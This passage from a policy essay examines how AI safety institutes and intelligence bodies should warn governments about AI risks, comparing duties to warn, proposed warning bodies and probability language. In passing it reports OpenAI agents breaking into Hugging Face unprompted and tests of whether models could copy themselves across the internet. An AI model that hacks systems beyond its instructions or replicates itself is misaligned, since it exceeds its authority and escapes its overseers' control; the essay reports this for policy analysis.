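Supporters also hope that a duty to warn would force ministers to respond. It wouldn't do so by itself: the European board has such a duty, and recipients can still ignore its warnings. Ministers would need their own duty to respond, such as the act-or-explain rule that applies to the board's recommendations.

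### The case against

The most serious objection to a duty to warn is that companies might stop cooperating. The British institute can test unreleased models only with the developer's consent, and a developer that expects an alarming result to go straight to a minister may share less.

In *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, Mulani and Whittlestone raised similar worries about making companies report to the government. Sensitive details might leak to competitors or criminals, and companies might avoid tests that could reveal risks. They also thought that compulsory or duplicate requests could reduce the amount and quality of what companies share. They therefore proposed a voluntary scheme with a single recipient and assurances about how officials would use the information.

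To address the worry about testing, Arnold and Llerena propose minimum requirements for risk assessments, so that a company couldn't avoid reporting a risk by not looking for it. This would work only where the law can compel the company. In Britain, a duty without a right of access would cover only the models that companies chose to show.

Another danger is that staff will over-warn to protect themselves. Suppose an institute's tests produce 40 worrying results a year, and four of them point to a real danger. If staff can get into trouble for a missed warning but not for a false one, they will send all 40. The minister will receive a warning about every nine days, 36 of the 40 will be false, and the four that matter will probably get no more attention than the rest.

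A duty could also attract political pressure. A minister who doesn't want bad news on record could appoint a compliant director, cut the budget or raise the threshold for a warning. But ministers can do the same to a body that is only permitted to warn, and then there may be no record that a warning was missing.

Companies may also confuse warning with regulation, particularly in the United States after the forced withdrawal of Mythos 5. If every warning is likely to end in a ban, companies will treat the testers as police. It would help if one body gave the warning and a separate official decided what to do.

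A narrow duty would meet most of these objections. Staff would have to tell one named official, in confidence, when a result crossed a threshold both sides had agreed beforehand. If they considered a warning and decided against it, they would write down why, so an inquiry could later judge the decision without punishing every honest mistake. The official would have to reply in writing. The duty wouldn't solve the problem of access, but it might not make it much worse, since companies already accept that the British institute talks privately to ministers.

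### Proposals for new warning bodies

Several American proposals would go further than giving an existing institute a duty to warn. They try to repair different parts of the process.

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes a process for handling reports of dual-use capabilities, which can serve both attack and defence, such as finding flaws in software. Anyone who discovers one, whether a developer or an outside researcher, would report it to a government coordinator. The coordinator would pass noteworthy reports to "defenders", the agencies and companies that could prepare for the threat. Working groups, each with a lead agency, would then act on the reports.

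This would close the gap that California and New York left, because the coordinator's main job would be to pass reports on. In the hypothetical hospital case, someone would have been required to call the official in charge of hospital security. The design also covers good news, since a model that finds flaws for attackers can help defenders repair them first.

In a related memo, Kraprayoon and colleagues propose making the Bureau of Industry and Security the coordinator and requiring developers to send it the results of their dual-use tests. The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, runs export controls, the kind of law that officials used to force Anthropic's models off the market in June 2026. A company would be reporting its most alarming results to an agency that could ban its product. Companies would probably disclose more to an office without that power.

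*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) covers an earlier point in the process, when someone inside a company has a concern to report. In one scenario, an AI company lets a new model automate much of its research. Some employees fear for national security, but they don't know which official to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. The paper proposes a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency, regular government interviews with companies' employees, and auditors based inside the companies. A preparedness unit would forecast dangerous abilities and alert national security advisers in an emergency.

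A hotline is cheap, and if Australia had set one up, OpenAI would not have had to report the Medicare break-in to a general inbox. Interviews and resident auditors would reveal more, but companies would have to agree to them.

The 2025 Federation of American Scientists memo proposes expanding the American testing centre into a body called CAISI+, whose director would by law be the principal adviser to the president and the National Security Council on AI risks. The director could put assessments into the president's daily intelligence briefing, call emergency meetings of senior officials and issue "Critical AI Threat Warnings" through the channels used for terrorism warnings.

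Of all the proposals, this one is most like a traditional warning office. It would give the director a legal position, which the 1979 warning officer lacked because that post rested on a directive. But the memo describes what the director would have authority to do, so most of these tools are powers rather than duties. It also leaves open whether the centre should be able to compel companies to provide models or records, and calls for the White House to study the question.

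By the memo's estimate, the centre would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run, roughly seven to fifteen times the present annual budget. Much of the difficulty is in building computers secure enough to hold a model's weights. The centre would take at least 18 months to reach full capacity, so if Congress acted in January 2027, it would be ready in mid-2028 at the earliest. If time horizons kept doubling every four months, they would grow more than twentyfold in those 18 months.

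The weekly AI risks council could start much sooner. Jen Easterly, who led the US cyber security agency until 2025, proposed it in August 2026 in the article that the Oman Observer carried. She argued that it needed no new agency or law. Technical leaders from the AI companies and senior intelligence and security officials would review the week's incidents, near misses and newly discovered abilities, including those of Chinese models, and ask "What is the most dangerous plausible story these signals could be telling us".

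Each meeting would produce a classified assessment with the most likely scenarios, the evidence for and against them, the gaps in that evidence and steps to reduce the risk. The White House official who received it could order more tests, call for an emergency response or take the matter to the president.

The council would close the gap between collecting signals and judging them. Because it would owe an assessment every week, it couldn't go months without stating a view, as an institute can. Its starting question should also help with the Watch Committee's old problem, because members could describe a danger without first agreeing that it was likely.

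Its weakness is that companies would help assess their own incidents in front of competitors and officials who can restrict their products. Easterly answers from experience that fierce competitors did share threat information in a similar group at the cyber security agency, although the work was hard and the results imperfect. But that group dealt mostly with attacks by outsiders, and a company has less reason to be frank when its own model carried out the attack.

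A council that can be set up without legislation is also easy to abolish. Intelligence leaders got rid of the warning officer's post in 2011, and a White House that no longer wanted the weekly assessments could stop holding the council's meetings. Congress could prevent this by writing the council, its weekly assessment and the official's duty to respond into law, but the council could start work before Congress voted.

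## Reporting evidence versus stating a judgement

If Congress or Parliament gave one of these bodies a duty to warn, its staff would still have to decide how far their warnings should go beyond the evidence. Many of them are scientists, who learn early not to claim what they haven't established. A false result misleads everyone who builds on it, and a researcher usually loses little by waiting a year for better data. Intelligence analysts, by contrast, work for people who can't wait. A president deciding whether to send an aircraft carrier needs a judgement about what is probably happening now, even if the evidence is inconclusive.

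*Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence known as ICD 203, states that US intelligence analysts' reports "should not avoid difficult judgments in order to minimize the risk of being wrong". Analysts must address how likely an event is, when it might happen and what form it might take. They should also explain any change from their earlier judgements and, where appropriate, name the signs that would change their minds again.

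### Fixed words for likelihood

In 1951 an American intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped produce it, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he had meant a probability of about 65 per cent, but a State Department official had taken the phrase to mean something much less likely. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what they had meant, and their figures ran from 20 to 80 per cent.

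Intelligence agencies now try to prevent this by tying each probability word to a numerical range. Britain's Defence Intelligence developed a common scale in the early 2000s, according to the UK government, and analysts across government use an updated version, the Probability Yardstick. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, has its own scale.

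| US, ICD 203 | UK yardstick | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: up to 5% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |
| Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: 10–20% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
| Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: 25–35% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: 40% to just under 50% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
| Likely: 55–80% | Likely or probable: 55–75% | Likely: 66–100% |
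| Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: 80–90% | Very likely: 90–100% |
| Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: 95% or more | Virtually certain: 99–100% |

The scales differ in ways that could matter. US intelligence analysts would call a 40 per cent chance of an attack "unlikely", while their British counterparts would call it a "realistic possibility", which sounds more urgent. Both would call a 60 per cent chance "likely", but the IPCC would call it "about as likely as not". The IPCC's ranges also overlap, so anything "very likely" is "likely" as well.

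British analysts express probability in words because most of their judgements don't rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55 per cent would look too precise. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) adds that the yardstick makes analysts commit to a judgement. It discourages sentences such as "if X were to occur then Y might happen", which only hint at one.

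### Likelihood is not confidence

Suppose two people each give a boxer a 50 per cent chance of winning. One has watched both fighters for years and thinks they are evenly matched. The other has never heard of either, so one phone call to a trainer could change that person's estimate a lot.

Intelligence analysts call this difference analytical confidence. British analysts rate it high, moderate or low based on their information, how rigorously they have examined it, and how complex and volatile the subject is. They are also supposed to explain what causes the remaining doubt and, if they can, how to reduce it. The IPCC has five confidence levels, based on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. It often prints a confidence level and a likelihood side by side, but ODNI forbids its analysts to put the two in the same sentence because readers easily mistake "high confidence" for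 "highly likely".

The IPCC's scale also shows that scientists can state probabilities when an institution asks them to. It is harder to tell whether the probabilities they choose are too cautious.

### The case that scientists under-warn

James Hansen, a NASA climate scientist, made the best-known complaint in *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (2007). That year the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The range left out future rapid changes in ice-sheet flow, which the models of the time could not represent. A planner could easily have taken 59 centimetres as the worst case.

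Hansen thought glaciologists were reporting current trends well, but he worried that their measurements were not becoming conclusions officials could use. To show what a straight-line projection might miss, he supposed that melting ice sheets added one centimetre to sea level between 2005 and 2015, and that the amount added doubled every decade. By 2095 the total would be 1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 256, or 511 centimetres. Hansen admitted that he couldn't prove the doubling time, and later satellite measurements don't show the ice sheets' contribution doubling in the second decade. But his complaint about the omitted danger did not depend on the doubling time.

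In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes, O'Reilly and Oppenheimer compared earlier projections with what had happened, to look for a wider pattern. Sea level had risen near the top of the IPCC's projected range, and Arctic summer ice had shrunk faster than most models predicted. They found overestimates too, but fewer. They called the pattern "erring on the side of least drama" and traced it partly to scientists' ideals of restraint and dispassion, since someone who fears looking emotional will demand stronger evidence for an alarming result than for a dull one.

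Their evidence is only suggestive, because they reviewed selected cases rather than a random sample of predictions, and several of the cases concerned global warming over the same few decades. Still, their explanation applies to any field where experts are criticized more for exaggerating than for understating.

The British institute's estimates of how fast AI was learning to hack also proved too low. But individual AI experts have greatly overestimated progress. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five to ten years, yet hospitals still employ many radiologists. Readers may therefore need to adjust cautious institutions' estimates of AI progress upward and bold individuals' estimates downward.

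### False alarms and politics

Warning offices have learned that people pay less attention to warnings after false alarms. In one example from science, NASA researchers announced in February 1992 that they had found record levels of an ozone-destroying chlorine compound over the far north, and warned that an ozone hole could open there. The air warmed, no hole appeared that spring, and critics called the announcement a scare story. People remembered it as a prediction, though the researchers had described only a possibility. In 2011 the Arctic did lose ozone on a scale comparable to the Antarctic hole.

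A judgement is also easier to change under political pressure than a measurement. A tester who reports that a model passed 60 per cent of its tasks can produce the logs, but an analyst who calls an attack "likely" can offer only reasons, and a minister who dislikes the word can ask the analyst to change it.

In September 2002 the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons under the authority of its Joint Intelligence Committee. The official review led by Lord Butler (2004) found that the dossier had not made the committee's warnings about thin intelligence clear enough, and that using the committee's name had given the material more weight than it deserved. Twenty years later, Britain's Defence Intelligence correctly predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine, publicly posting Vladimir Putin's plan a week before Russian troops entered the country.

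The two cases show what an AI institute would need before it made public judgements, though not whether making them is safe. American analysts who think someone has distorted their work can go to an ombudsman, who ODNI says must operate independently. A scientist at an AI institute would want the same option if the director softened their judgement about a company's model.

### L'Aquila and the danger of reassurance

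Keeping quiet also has risks. By early 2009, months of small earthquakes had frightened people in the Italian city of L'Aquila. A laboratory technician, Giampaolo Giuliani, was predicting a large one from radon gas measurements, a method seismologists don't trust. On 31 March the national civil protection department brought a panel of experts to the city. They considered a major earthquake unlikely but did not rule it out.

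Bernardo De Bernardinis, the department's deputy head, told a television interviewer before the meeting that scientists had assured him there was no danger because the small shocks were releasing energy. He agreed that residents could relax with a glass of wine. Six days later, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people. Relatives testified that some victims would normally have slept outdoors after strong shocks, but stayed inside that night because officials had reassured them.

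In 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six experts of manslaughter. The prosecution's case was about what they had and hadn't told people about the risk of an earthquake, though many people abroad thought Italy was punishing scientists for failing to predict one. An appeal court acquitted the six experts in 2014 and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years.

A run of small earthquakes can multiply the chance of a large one a hundredfold and still leave it below one per cent a day. It was therefore fair to judge a large earthquake unlikely, but false to say there was no danger. The experts did not explain the difference to the public themselves, so people heard an official's version instead. A scientific body that declines to interpret its findings likewise leaves that to others, who may know less and have more reason to calm people down.

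### Two British texts on AI and hacking

The British government has published both kinds of text on the same subject. In May 2025 its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, published *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, which uses the yardstick throughout. Seven months later the AI Security Institute published its trends report, with a notice that it "should not be read as a forecast".

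| Subject | AI Security Institute, December 2025 | NCSC, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that AI carries out alone | Models "still struggle" with realistic attacks that have several stages | Fully automated advanced attacks are "unlikely to 2027" (25–35%) |
| Direction of change | The length of hacking task that models can complete doubles about every eight months | AI will "almost certainly" make parts of an intrusion more effective (95% or more) |
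| Spread to more attackers | Open models trail closed ones by four to eight months | AI tools will "highly likely" give more states and criminals the means to break in (80–90%) |
| Limits of the text | Tests may underestimate what models can do | "Technical surprise is likely" (55–75%) |

The institute shows how its staff tested the models but leaves readers to judge whether to worry. The NCSC tells readers how much to worry but shows very little of the evidence, some of which is secret. It also gives no confidence ratings, so outsiders cannot tell which of its judgements would change first. This is a serious gap because the NCSC considers a surprise more likely than not.

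There is now some reason to doubt the NCSC's judgement that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely. By May 2026 the AI Security Institute had seen two models complete one of its simulated attacks from start to finish, and in July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. It is debatable whether the break-in was an "advanced" attack in the NCSC's sense. Even if it was, one event can't show that the judgement was poor, because about three in ten events that British analysts call "unlikely" should happen.

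In January 2024, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat* said AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of attacks over the next two years. That period has ended, but this earlier judgement is also difficult to check, because doing so requires knowing how many attacks there would have been without AI.

The institute does sometimes make judgements, but without a probability scale. It said it was "plausible" that present trends "may" lead to artificial general intelligence in the coming years, a claim that almost no outcome could contradict. It also wrote that models were "currently unlikely" to succeed in copying themselves across the real internet. On the government's own yardstick, "unlikely" means a chance of roughly one in three. The scientists almost certainly meant a much smaller chance, but a minister used to reading intelligence papers might not realise that.

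### Where the probability goes missing

A probability yardstick helps only if readers see its terms. *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, in its November 2026 review, the agency judged it "highly likely" that attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028. ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026), an Associated Press story, uses "will likely" in its opening sentence and "will" in its headline. On the yardstick, the opening sentence expresses less certainty than the NCSC did, and the headline expresses more.

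The press is only partly to blame, because the headline of the agency's own announcement, NCSC's *Cyber chief*, gives no probability either: "UK facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years". In June, Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* had also dropped the probability from an NCSC judgement about attacks on old technology, reporting that hackers "will" carry them out. *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, from the defence think tank RUSI, kept the word "likely" in the same judgement.

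This gives scientists a fair reason to be wary, since a stronger word may appear in print even when they choose the right one. But holding back offers limited protection, as Reuters attributed Burnham's stronger words to the institute anyway.

### One finding rewritten as a judgement

At the institute's eight-month doubling time, models that managed one-hour hacking tasks in mid-2025 would manage eight-hour ones by mid-2027. An analyst might have turned that into the following invented judgement:

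> By mid-2027, at least one AI model is likely to succeed half the time at hacking tasks that take an expert eight hours. There is a realistic possibility that this will happen by the end of 2026. Confidence in this judgement is moderate because the trend has lasted for more than two years, but few of the tests used tasks this long, and none took place on a defended network. Two successive models well above the trend would bring these dates forward. Organisations that need 15 months to replace vulnerable systems should start by March 2026.

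The finding is the same, but the reader now has a date, a probability, a sign to watch for and a deadline. The head of a hospital trust could take these to a board meeting, which would be hard to do with a doubling time.

It would also have been too cautious, because Mythos Preview was completing such tasks by May 2026, more than a year before the main date. Even so, a hospital that began work in March would have been better off than one still waiting for a forecast.

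The rewritten version risks more of the institute's reputation. Its experts chose "likely" and "moderate" by judgement, not by formula, and another group might have chosen differently. If progress had stalled, the institute would have led hospitals to spend money early, and the next company it criticised would have brought that up. The rewritten version's last sentence also goes beyond science into advice, which some staff might refuse to sign.

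The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes the trends report as a summary to "cut through hype and misinformation", and the press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, contrasts its "hard numbers" with speculation. Once ministers have presented a report that way, any statement it makes about the future looks like a lapse. But readers are still likely to extrapolate from a chart with a doubling time, and they will make their forecasts without knowing that the institute regarded eight months as an upper bound.

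### What "highly uncertain" leaves open

In their letter to Burnham, the institute's directors stated a judgement without a number and used "highly uncertain" twice, in different senses. In one passage, they apply it to how far AI will speed up its own development, which is uncertainty about the world. In the other, "We believe, though remain highly uncertain" describes their own state of mind and introduces a claim about what AI "could" do.

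The phrase is closer to a confidence rating than to a probability, and the words around it don't give a clear probability either. "Could" fits any chance above zero. "We believe" suggests more than an even chance to some readers and a hunch to others. When American analysts and policy officials put numbers on common expressions, they agreed fairly well about "likely" but not about "we believe" or "might". The policy officials also tended to choose lower numbers than the analysts, so they may read a vague warning as less probable than the analysts meant.

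Burnham instead treated the directors' uncertain view of what might happen as a description of the present. In the transcript that Byrne published, Burnham reads out the second passage and then tells the committee, "That is where we find ourselves today."

Whether the missing number matters depends on what a government might do with it. In money terms, a precaution that works is worth buying if

p × L > C

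where p is the probability of the harm, L is the loss it would cause and C is the cost of the precaution. Suppose that the loss would be £20 billion. Placing inspectors in AI companies for £200 million would be worthwhile if the chance of harm were above 1 per cent, and almost any reading of the letter supports that. A measure costing £8 billion would need a chance above 40 per cent, and there the letter gives no guidance. Vague warnings are good enough for cheap precautions, which may be one reason why governments so often answer them with reviews and committees.

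The directors may not have had a number they could honestly give. Under the British method, they could still have written "a realistic possibility", rated their confidence low and explained what would raise it, such as access to the companies' records of how much research AI now does. Burnham would then have known what to ask Anthropic and OpenAI for.

### Findings and judgements in the same document

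Analysts and scientists could both keep most of what they want if each document separated evidence from judgement. Intelligence rules already require something like this. ODNI tells analysts to distinguish information from assumptions and judgements. Britain's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), who sets standards for government analysts, asks them to separate judgements that rest on evidence from those that rest only on assumptions.

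A trends report could open with one page of judgements signed by a named official, each with a probability, a confidence rating and the evidence that would change it. The test results would follow, signed by the scientists who produced them. A wrong judgement would then not invalidate the measurements. The findings could also still be published if a minister wanted a judgement removed, and readers would notice the gap.

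The IPCC has moved in this direction since Hansen's complaint. In 2021 it gave a likely sea-level rise of 63 to 101 centimetres by 2100 under very high emissions. It added that it could not rule out a rise approaching two metres, though it had low confidence in that projection. A port authority can build for the likely range and also check how a two-metre rise would affect the port.

The institute has so far published its evidence and its opinions separately. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), an October post, gives the institute's "view" that progress in AI has outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk. Someone who had read only the trends report, published ten months earlier, would have missed it. Publishing both in one document would fix that, but journalists could still quote the first page and ignore the rest, and a run of false alarms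 could still damage the institute's reputation, because few people remember which part of a report a failed prediction came from.

A published record of past judgements would help with that. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An analyst who gives a 30 per cent chance scores 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25 every time, so an average below 0.25 shows that the judgements contain some information. A body that says only that events "could" happen can't be scored this way, because it hasn't stated a probability.

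For hacking, Britain can also divide the work between two organisations. On 1 December 2026 the institute reported that two models had solved its hardest test. The same day, NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, which explained what this meant for organisations. According to KBY Technologies, the advice was to expose fewer systems to the internet and install security fixes within hours. The institute's scientists could stick to their results because NCSC had the job of interpreting them. No comparable public body assesses the risk of losing control of AI, so when the institute's directors wrote to Burnham about it, they had to supply both the evidence and the judgement.
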